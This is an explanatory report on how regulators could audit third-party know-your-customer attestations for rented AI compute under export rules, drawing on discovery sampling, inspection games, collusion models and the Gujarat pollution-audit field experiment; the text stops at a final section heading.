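# How regulators can check compliance attestations without seeing the underlying data

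## What a regulator knows when it receives only a yes or a no

A compliance attestation is a signed statement that a person or firm meets a rule. Governments rely on attestations where they cannot inspect the records themselves or prefer not to. For example, an accountant signs that a company's books give a fair picture, or a testing firm signs that a factory's smoke stays under the legal limit, and the regulator accepts the signature without checking the books or measuring the smoke. This saves public money and keeps records private, but the regulator then depends on the signer, who may have done the work badly or signed falsely for money.

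Officials and researchers have begun to consider the same arrangement for rented computing power. Training and running advanced AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, which many companies rent from compute providers (cloud or data-center operators) instead of buying. A government that bars certain foreign firms from buying the chips will want to know whether those firms are renting them. Customer records would show this, but neither the customers nor the providers want to hand them over. An outside body could read the records and tell the government only whether each customer passes or fails. No such body appears to vet compute customers at scale today.

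### Four parties and what each one sees

The customer rents the chips and knows everything of interest: who owns it, who pays the bills, what it is computing and for whom.

The compute provider sees an account name, a payment method, an address, and how many chips ran for how long. It often cannot see what the chips computed. It knows who is behind the customer only if it asked and got a true answer.

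The intermediary, an outside body, runs what banks call a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is, who owns it and whether serving it is legal. The intermediary collects identity papers, company register extracts, ownership charts and contracts, and keeps them with its reasoning in a file that auditors call working papers. The government receives only the conclusion.

A government may also not want to share its intelligence reports, license applications and drafts of its next blacklist with a private vetting firm. An honest firm can therefore approve a customer that some official already knows to be a front.

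A recent case from Malaysia suggests how a compliance check can miss the real customer. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relayed a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at a data center in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In such a deal, the name on the contract may well be the operator's. A check that stops at the contract, or only compares that name with a blacklist, would then return a pass. To identify Alibaba, someone has to ask who the chips are running for and verify the answer.

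A pass can also become outdated. On Monday, November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put the Singapore-based company Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, barring it from US-made semiconductors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. By the next day, Malaysia was advising its data-center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted firms, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If an intermediary had certified the previous Friday that Megaspeed was not on the list, the certificate would have been correct when signed but useless by Monday evening. A regulator that receives only a yes therefore also needs at least the date of the check and the exact question it answered.

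### Why governments want the check and customers resist it

The proposal to apply bank-style checks to computing dates from 2023, when Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers renting at the largest scale. They reasoned that the most capable AI models need so much computing power that only a few companies can supply it, which makes those suppliers a practical point for oversight. They also saw a gap in the export controls on chips, because a firm that could not buy chips could still rent them abroad.

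By 2024 this had grown into a scheme with the compute provider as go-between. The regulator sets the rules and checks that the provider complies, and the provider checks the AI company and reports violations. A further step is to use a separate intermediary, because the provider's revenue comes from the customers it would be judging. This conflict of interest is most serious with leading AI firms, some of which run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with one large cloud company. A regulator learns little from a provider's report on its own parent company or biggest partner.

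The US government took up a version of the idea early. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected. It told the department that it had "grave concerns" about harm to companies across the industry and to users around the world who value the privacy and security of personal and commercial information, and that the rule would ultimately hurt US national security too.

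The worry about data has substance, even though a trade association can be expected to oppose new duties on its members. Ownership records can expose an investor who wants to stay private. A rival can infer from the size and timing of a computing order that a new model is on the way. A law-abiding foreign customer may not want the US government to have its papers, and a provider that insists on them can lose the business to one that does not. Using an intermediary keeps the files out of the state's hands, but that meets only some of these objections. Somebody still collects the papers, and a single body holding the files of thousands of companies is an attractive target for thieves.

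### The export rule of November 2026

For most of the cloud era, US export law did not restrict renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore give remote access to firms in places where sending the chips themselves required a license.

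That changed on November 19, 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. "Interim final" means that the rule binds at once while the agency still takes comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. The government's stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the government's current term for artificial intelligence, after an executive order that replaced the one with the other.)

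Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". That group lists the states under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip introduced in 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI.

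Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes features of the rule that affect what a customer check would have to cover. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single unit. A data center that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, and so does a holder of the chips who had no part in the original sale. Data centers that provided such service before the rule's publication have 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, are exempt.

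Morrison Foerster also lists the threshold and the method of adding up compute among the points on which industry should consider commenting. The method matters for attestations because, if the total covers several customers, a yes or no about one customer doesn't settle whether the data center needs a license, and the intermediary would have to certify the total.

"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in US export law than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is so or will be, as well as certainty, as the law firm Dorsey (2025) explained in connection with an earlier rule. An exporter who suspects that a tenant fronts for a Chinese company, and deliberately doesn't ask, may already "know" in the legal sense. This gives a compute provider a reason to want an outside check, though perhaps not a very thorough one, because a provider with many passes on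 file could argue that it had no cause for suspicion. It is unclear whether the bureau would accept that argument, and until someone settles the question, the market may well favor intermediaries who ask little.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes companies do the checking themselves. Data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on the firms they serve and find out whether anyone in the countries of concern owns or controls those firms, even through other companies. The bureau's summary and outline of the changes provide for no accredited intermediary, no certificate that a customer can carry from one provider to the next and no outside audit of the due diligence. The reporting duty they do mention is a condition for shipping chips without a license to US-headquartered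 companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.

A separate January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and Macau comes a little closer. It requires the company that ultimately receives the chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). It also requires a laboratory to test the chips in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the lab needs relevant qualifications, must meet conflict-of-interest requirements and may not be under the control of a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The lab may test a representative sample from a batch. American export law therefore already provides for an independent checker of hardware, but the company that serves the people using the hardware still vets them itself. Researchers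 have proposed audits for chip exports and for cloud use, but a government that adopted one of these designs would face the difficulty that the rest of this chain creates.

### Honest error, laxity and corruption

The difficulty is the false pass: a yes given to a customer that should have failed. False passes have three quite different causes.

Honest error happens when an intermediary does competent work and still gets the answer wrong, for example because a customer supplied a skillfully forged shareholder register. A lax intermediary does too little work, such as skipping the ownership chart or accepting the customer's word for it, and so misses violations among all kinds of customers. A corrupt intermediary may vet nearly everyone properly but knowingly pass a few customers who should fail, for a bribe or to keep an important client. Better methods reduce honest error, and a lax firm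 needs more hours and stricter standards. More hours will not help with a corrupt firm, because it already knows which customers should fail.

Suppose an intermediary vets 10,000 customers, of whom 50 should fail. A careful intermediary catches 90 percent of those 50, and a lax one catches 20 percent. A corrupt one approves five of the 50 because they are favored clients, and catches 90 percent of the other 45. For simplicity, assume that none of the three rejects a customer who should pass.

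| Intermediary | Refusals reported | False passes | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | 5 | Customers who fooled a competent check |
| Lax | 10 | 40 | Most who try |
| Corrupt | about 40 | about 10 | The five favored clients, and four or five who fooled the check |

The regulator sees only the number of refusals, which is the number of customers who should fail multiplied by the share of them that the intermediary catches. The regulator knows neither of those figures. Forty refusals could equally come from a corrupt intermediary with 50 ineligible customers or a careful, honest one with 45.

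A regulator can spot the lax intermediary from its 10 refusals only if it has some idea of how many customers are ineligible. If intelligence suggests that between 40 and 60 customers ought to fail, a careful intermediary should report about 36 to 54 refusals, so 10 is too few. Without such an estimate, the regulator can't distinguish the lax intermediary from a careful one with 11 ineligible customers, which would also report about 10 refusals. Such estimates are hard to get because ineligible customers try to hide that they are ineligible.

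Even a regulator who somehow knew that the figure was 50 would have trouble identifying the corrupt intermediary, because the number of customers caught depends partly on chance. If each ineligible customer has an independent 90 percent chance of being caught, the careful intermediary's total will usually be between 41 and 49 and the corrupt one's between about 36 and 45, so a report of 42 or 43 could come from either.

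Real vetting also wrongly refuses some customers, which makes the careful and corrupt intermediaries harder to tell apart. If each wrongly refuses just one percent of the 9,950 customers who should pass, its total rises by about 100. The careful intermediary then reports around 145 refusals and the corrupt one around 140, while chance alone can easily move either figure by ten. A lax firm that learns what number the regulator expects can also reach it without catching anyone, by refusing just 35 small customers who are unlikely to complain.

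The damage depends on who receives the false passes as well as how many there are. The lax intermediary lets through four times as many ineligible customers as the corrupt one. But a customer who pays for a pass probably has more to gain from the chips than one who gets through because nobody checked, and the corrupt intermediary's five favored clients may include the firm the government wrote the rule to stop.

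To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs evidence from outside the count. It can inspect the working papers to see whether they support the conclusions, as public inspectors already do with audit firms' files. Re-performance goes further, with someone independent repeating the original check and comparing the results. This is called a backcheck when the cases are chosen at random and the visit is unannounced. A regulator can also run covert tests, sending in invented customers whose correct result it already knows, or study an intermediary's conclusions for statistical patterns that no single conclusion would show. Where the files are too sensitive to leave the building, managed access lets cleared inspectors in under agreed limits on what they may see, copy and report. Legal liability for false statements discourages the intermediary from making them and gives courts a reason to examine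 the file. Each of these methods has been used in practice, mostly in financial audit, pollution control, company formation, health care and arms control.

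## Theory: how much checking is enough to detect and deter false attestations

Every recheck costs money, so a regulator will normally repeat only part of an intermediary's work. How much it needs to repeat depends on its aim. Rechecking a few hundred files is often enough to detect a lax intermediary. Making it unprofitable to sell even a single pass requires rechecking far more files or imposing very large penalties. The theory behind both aims comes from arms control, taxation and the economics of organizations.

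### How many files to recheck

Suppose that a share p of an intermediary's passes are false, and that the regulator picks n passes at random and repeats the check on each. Assume for now that the second check always gets the right answer. Any one pass is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, and the regulator catches at least one false pass with probability

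1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of passes are false, a regulator who rechecks ten has just under a 10 percent chance of finding at least one false pass. Rechecking 100 raises the chance to 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 299 rechecks. Auditors call this discovery sampling, and the US Government Accountability Office's guide *Statistical Sampling* has a section on it.

The formula treats the pile of files as endless. In a real pile, each sound file that the regulator takes out raises the share of false ones among the rest, which helps a little. If d of the N passes are false, the chance of missing all of them is

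(N − d)! (N − n)! / [N! (N − d − n)!]

where the exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to that one. With 2,000 passes, of which 20 are false, about 277 rechecks are enough for 95 percent. With 10,000 passes the number is 294, and with a million it is 299, so the sample hardly grows with the size of the intermediary. Small intermediaries are expensive to check, however. One with 200 passes, two of them false, needs 155 rechecks. Ten firms of that size would need 1,550 between them, against 277 for a single firm that did all their work. A government that spreads the files over many small firms, so that thieves have no single target, pays for it in inspections.

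The recheck can also miss false passes. If it catches only 60 percent of them, the share of files that the regulator would identify as false drops from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and the regulator needs 498 rechecks instead of 299. Plant-health inspectors, who open part of a shipment to look for pests, have the same problem. According to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), one of their international standards lists "efficacy of detection" among the parameters for choosing a sample.

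If a regulator rechecks a sample of 299 passes with a perfect second check and finds none that are false, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all passes are false. An intermediary with 10,000 customers could still have nearly 100 false passes.

Corruption is much harder to find this way than laxity. The table shows the same three intermediaries, with 10,000 customers each, again on the assumption that the second check is perfect.

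| Intermediary | False passes | Chance that 299 rechecks find at least one | Rechecks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 40 | 70 percent | about 720 |
| Corrupt | about 10 | 26 percent | about 2,580 |
| Careful | 5 | 14 percent | about 4,490 |

Even when the regulator finds a false pass, it may be an honest mistake, since the careful firm makes five such mistakes. Someone then has to read the file to see why the intermediary got it wrong.

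It helps to decide first how many false passes would do real harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, takes this approach. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* that the agency measures a sample by its chance of including at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of material, roughly what a bomb requires.

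A loose equivalent in computing is a blacklisted company that wants about 760 H100 chips, the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. It could rent them through 38 front companies with 20 chips each. A regulator that randomly rechecked 299 of 10,000 passes would have a 69 percent chance of checking at least one of the fronts. If the company rented all 760 chips through a single front, the chance would be only 3 percent, but a regulator that also rechecked every customer with more than 20 chips would be certain to check that front. Researchers have used similar arithmetic to propose inspection rates for exported AI chips.

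### Sealing the files before the draw

These numbers hold only if the intermediary cannot adjust its files to the sample. An intermediary that learns in advance which customers the regulator will pick can vet only those customers properly. One that can edit its files after the sample is drawn can add an ownership chart and a backdated memo. Dresher (1962) raised the same concern about arms control in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warning that a violator might tamper with the whole population of items from which the inspector samples.

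Before the regulator chooses which attestations to check, the intermediary should therefore send it a numbered list of all of them, with the date and conclusion of each, and seal the file behind every one. The regulator should then draw numbers from the list, preferably using a random source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held after the sealing date. Otherwise a bribed official could steer the draw away from certain customers.

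An intermediary can seal a file without handing it over by sending a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file. Changing even a comma produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to alter the file and keep the old string. When the regulator draws a file, it runs the program on whatever the intermediary hands over and compares the result with the string it already holds. An outsider normally can't learn anything about the contents from the string, but if the file is a short, standard form, they could compute the hash of every plausible version and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each file before hashing it prevents this.

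A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was sealed, so it can't detect a file that was forged before then. The draw also can't select customers the intermediary left off the list. To notice that they are missing, the regulator needs an independent count, perhaps from the compute provider's billing system. The regulator also has to treat a lost file as a failed one, because otherwise the intermediary has an incentive to lose files that would fail.

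### How large the penalty has to be

An intermediary that cares only about money will refuse to sell a pass if

q × F > G

where q is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from selling. With a gain of $2 million and a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than $10 million. F covers everything that the intermediary loses on detection, including the bribe if it has to give that back. The economist Gary Becker developed this approach to crime and punishment in 1968, and a large literature on tax compliance follows it, as Ravikumar and Zhang note.

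The condition fails if the intermediary cannot pay the fine. A firm with $3 million in assets can't pay more than that, however large the fine, so the chance of detection would have to be above two-thirds to deter it. A firm with $1 million would gain from selling the pass even if detection were certain. An established firm may fear losing its license more than a fine, because it would lose years of future fees. A government can also require insurance or a bond to cover the fine.

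Here q is the chance that the regulator detects the particular false pass a corrupt intermediary sold. It is easily confused with the chance of finding some false pass somewhere, which is much higher. If the regulator rechecks 299 of 10,000 passes and recognizes 60 percent of the false ones it sees, q is only 1.8 percent. Deterring a $2 million sale would then take a penalty of about $111 million. With a $10 million penalty, the regulator would have to recheck a third of all the files. A sample large enough to expose a lax firm can therefore be too small to deter a corrupt one.

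### Why both sides act at random

The regulator also reacts to what it expects the intermediary to do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The subject grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

In a hypothetical case, a customer offers the intermediary $2 million for a false pass on a single file. A recheck costs the regulator $10,000. A false pass does $5 million of damage if it goes undetected, but a recheck always catches it in time to prevent the damage. The penalty is $10 million, so an intermediary that sells the pass and is caught loses a net $8 million.

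| | Intermediary stays honest | Intermediary sells the pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator rechecks** | Regulator: −$10,000; intermediary: $0 | Regulator: −$10,000; intermediary: −$8 million |
| **Regulator does not recheck** | Regulator: $0; intermediary: $0 | Regulator: −$5 million; intermediary: +$2 million |

No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable, because one side can always gain by changing only its own behavior. If the regulator never rechecks, the intermediary sells, so the regulator starts to recheck. The intermediary then becomes honest, and the regulator can save $10,000 by no longer rechecking. The only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, is for both to choose at random. The regulator rechecks 20 percent of the time, which makes selling and honesty equally profitable on average. The intermediary sells one time in 500, because the expected damage then equals the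 $10,000 cost of a recheck.

Doubling the penalty to $20 million reduces the regulator's work but does not reduce cheating. The regulator now needs to recheck only 10 percent of the time, and the intermediary still sells one time in 500.

A regulator does much better if it can credibly commit to a recheck rate in advance. If it announces a rate slightly above 20 percent, the intermediary's best response is to stay honest. The regulator then spends about $2,000 per file on rechecks and suffers no damage. Without the announcement, its expected cost is $10,000 per file, of which $8,000 is damage from the occasional sale. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) calls the same approach "inspector leadership" in arms inspection. The regulator can announce the rate without announcing when it will visit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo,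 Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial with pollution auditors in India that made the probability of a backcheck public but sent the inspectors unannounced.

The promise to recheck intermediaries is hard to keep because, once they are honest, almost every recheck comes back clean and looks like a waste of money to whoever sets the budget. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) studied this problem for income tax in *Delegation as Commitment*. In their model, a government can get the full benefit of a binding promise by delegating audit policy to a manager and rewarding the manager based on overall results that the public can observe. Giving the rechecks to a separate agency with its own budget might work similarly.

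Munich's public transport shows what happens when checks aren't random enough. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection, the right rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the city's actual figures were close to this. The fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before an inspection began. An intermediary could similarly learn that the regulator always draws its sample in March, or never checks small customers. Avenhaus also reports a result from arms control that inspectors should put more effort where cheaters have more to gain, and that cheating will still be concentrated there.

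Another weakness appears if the intermediary can count the visits. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyzes an inspector who has only a few inspections to use over a longer series of periods. If the inspector can make one visit a year, in any month, and the penalty is as large as the reward for a successful violation, von Stengel's formula implies that each month from January to November should have a 1 in 13 chance of a visit, and December a 2 in 13 chance. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector can commit to the schedule, the other side acts legally as long as any inspections remain. But after a visit in March, the intermediary is free to cheat until the new year. A regulator should therefore avoid letting an intermediary know that it has had its last visit.

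### Paying to learn the truth

Economists arrived at random checks differently, by asking what contract two parties would sign if one knew the facts and the other could learn them only at a cost. In one reading of the model in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), a firm knows what its project has earned and an outside investor must pay for an audit to find out. If the contract has to fix in advance which outcomes lead to an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits it only if it says it can't pay.

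The investor checks the claims that would benefit the firm if they were false. For an intermediary, those are mostly the passes. The investor should also recheck a few refusals, in case a lax firm has inflated their number.

Townsend then allows random audits and shows, in an example with two possible earnings levels, that they can do better than the fixed rule. Suppose that every claim of low earnings is audited and that a firm caught hiding high earnings loses everything. The investor can then skip some audits without making lying worthwhile, and the savings can make one side better off without hurting the other. If the punishment can be made severe enough, the audit rate can fall almost to zero. An intermediary with few assets can't be punished that severely, so a regulator can rely on this result only to a limited extent.

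Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the analysis to taxes and insurance in 1989. They found that random audits are optimal under very general conditions, and that a government should also reward people whom it audits and finds truthful. Rewards could help a regulator deter poor firms, because even a firm with little to lose in fines can lose a bonus. But if a firm can lose only $3 million and the regulator rechecks 20 percent of files, the regulator would have to offer more than $7 million for every rechecked file that holds up to make the firm turn down a $2 million bribe. A government might pay that for a few very sensitive customers, but it is unlikely to do so for 2,000 files a year.

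*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), a later paper, considers a principal who can audit only some of the people who want a share of a resource. It finds that the best plan combines random audits "targeted" at certain claims with changes to how much each person gets. A regulator of computing might apply this by randomly selecting some of the largest orders for audit and capping how much an unaudited customer can rent.

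### When the intermediary and the customer collude

The discussion so far has taken the $2 million bribe as given. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines where such a payment comes from, using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a factory engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a flat wage is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer has no reason to lie.

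If the worker can secretly repay the engineer for a favorable report, the owner may learn nothing. The engineer and the worker can avoid any penalty the owner attaches to a bad report by hiding the faults, and then share what they saved. In Tirole's extreme case, the engineer is useless and the owner would do better not to hire one. Tirole notes that this result is weaker if the owner can also observe an outcome that depends on the true quality and can tie the engineer's pay to it. A government could observe such an outcome if it later learned from other sources who used the chips.

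The secret payment is often a favor rather than money. Tirole mentions defense contractors who hire officials they have dealt with, and who can always say they hired them for their talent. A compute provider could similarly send consulting work to a friendly vetting firm. Long relationships make these favors easier to arrange, which Tirole says is why organizations move supervisors around and hire outside consultants who know less but owe no favors. He also expects organizations to rely on rigid rules, because a supervisor with no discretion has little to sell. For an intermediary, that could mean passing only customers who supply every document on a fixed list, which would probably turn away some legitimate customers with unusual paperwork.

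Punishing customers more harshly can make collusion worse. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) presents a model in which raising the punishment for a dishonest manager also raises the bribe that the manager may offer the auditor. Suppose a customer would lose $2 million by failing the vetting, and would therefore pay up to $2 million for a pass. If the government adds a $4 million fine for every customer that fails, the customer will pay up to $6 million. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter the intermediary then rises from $10 million to $30 million. Letting customers off doesn't solve the problem, since auditors in this model are useful only if the manager's liability is high. The paper finds that the best contract may include random audits by external auditors, who cost more but, by assumption, never collude.

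The outlook is worse for a principal that cannot commit to audits. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that if the auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not help.

A better remedy may be to require the intermediary to report "hard" information, meaning evidence it can hide but not forge. Collusion then costs the principal nothing extra, according to *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000). *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) adds that the frequency of audits makes no difference when a colluding auditor can only hide evidence, but matters when the auditor can falsify it.

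A bare "yes" is about the softest information an intermediary can give, because it comes with nothing the regulator can verify. A regulator could address this by accepting a pass only if the sealed file contains an extract digitally signed by the company register. The intermediary could not forge the extract and would gain nothing by hiding it. But a register lists the legal shareholders, and deciding whether they are acting for somebody else still takes judgment, so an intermediary can still sell a favourable answer.

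### Assumptions that real regimes break

The deterrence condition requires the regulator to know what a false pass is worth, and a blacklisted company will not publish what it would pay. If the bribe is $5 million instead of $2 million, a 20 percent chance of a $10 million penalty is no longer enough to deter it. Calculating detection requires fewer assumptions. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the game theorist Akira Okada explains that when the inspector only wants to find a violation quickly, the best strategies depend on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Predicting whether a scheme will deter violations also requires assumptions about what each side wants. A regulator can therefore justify a sample of 299 files with arithmetic, but still has to rely partly on a guess about the bribe when setting a $10 million penalty.

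The models also depend on the inspector being honest. Kofman and Lawarree assume this, and Tirole remarks that a special police corps to check the police "does not solve everything". An inspector can also be lax without being bribed. A government that is courting investment in data centers may not want its inspectors to find that the largest one serves a blacklisted firm, and an inspector who understands this can look less closely.

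Most of these models assume that the second check reveals the truth. Townsend states outright that verification is without error. The figure of 498 files allows for misses, but it is based on the same 60 percent chance of recognizing each false pass. A forged shareholder register that fooled a competent first checker will probably fool a second one who relies on the same document. If the second check cannot recognize the best-disguised front companies, checking more files will not find them, and the regulator needs different evidence, such as payment records or intelligence.

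A second check can also reject a sound pass. Suppose it rejects 2 percent of sound passes and catches 60 percent of false ones. If 1 percent of passes are false, 299 rechecks will produce about six false alarms and two real detections, so the regulator can't punish anyone based on the recheck alone. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest intermediary can still be punished. In Avenhaus's model, consistent honesty stops being an equilibrium once false alarms are possible, although the inspector can restore it by choosing the false-alarm rate and announcing it credibly in advance. If an honest intermediary has a 2 percent risk of the penalty and a dishonest one has a 20 percent risk, only the 18-point difference deters dishonesty. The penalty needed to offset a $2 million gain then rises from $10 million to about $11.1 million.

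## Randomized trials in which the auditors were themselves audited

Two large field experiments have measured how people's reports change when they expect a second check. One, in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010, studied private auditors who told a regulator whether factories obeyed pollution limits, a job close to that of a compliance intermediary. The other, in Indonesia in 2003 and 2004, studied village officials who accounted for their own spending on roads. Both experiments assigned the new rules by lottery, so the groups differed only by chance at the start.

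### Cheap audits in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat created India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996, because government inspections seemed unable to enforce pollution limits. A factory that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

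Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. The board hardly looked at them, and industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

For a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, an audit with three visits and proper sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could be had for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required samples. Honest firms had trouble competing. In an earlier draft, Duflo and colleagues note that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business to focus on consulting. A regulator of compute providers could also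 check whether audit fees are too low to pay for the work, without opening any customer files.

### The four changes

The trial covered all 473 plants that had to hire a private auditor of this kind in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

For the 233 plants, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and leave a small profit, from a central pool the researchers had raised. Engineering colleges then made unannounced backchecks of a random 20 percent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days later. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they had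 no clients of their own to protect.

The fourth change came in the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. The researchers scored each auditor on each pollutant as

(audit reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of the backcheck readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. Each auditor's score was the mean of two averages, one for water pollutants and one for air pollutants. A weakness of such a score is that an overstatement for one pollutant can cancel an understatement for another. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

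Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the comparison group, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might check their work. Those visits show how auditors reported under the ordinary system.

### What the backchecks found

Ordinary auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks. Their reports were 29 percentage points more likely than the backchecks to show a pollutant within the legal limit. About 56 percent of the backcheck readings in this group were within the limit.

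The false readings clustered just under the limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 percent of the backchecks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the government had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet, the backchecks should have clustered there too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors invented readings, since an auditor who invents a number has little reason to make it especially low.

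The reforms removed 23 of the 29 points of false compliance.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, in audits | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, in backchecks | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Extra compliance in audits compared with backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |
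| Average audit reading minus backcheck, all pollutants | −0.30 standard deviations | about −0.09 standard deviations |

To test whether the reforms had simply attracted more honest firms, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the reforms than at a plant that had hired it. It also reported pollution 0.13 standard deviations higher at plants under the reforms. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that is a difference of about 27 milligrams per liter, when the legal limit is 30. When the within-firm comparison uses the backchecks, the result is in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12), because far fewer readings are available.

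These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when the terms of the job changed, so more training would not have helped much. The same may be true of a vetting firm that skips ownership charts, if its clients prefer that it skip them.

### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution at plants under the reforms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

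The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, perhaps because the board punished extreme violations more harshly. In its records, when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the resulting actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 50 percent over the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Truthful attestations about compute customers would likewise change little if the government rarely acted on a "no".

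The project also tested more frequent visits by government inspectors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results. Visits roughly doubled, from two to four per plant each year, and plants received more citations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remained between a visit and a serious penalty.

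In each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit, and under the ordinary system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to skip the audit. A customer who expects to fail vetting could similarly look for a compute provider that does not require it.

### Which change did the work

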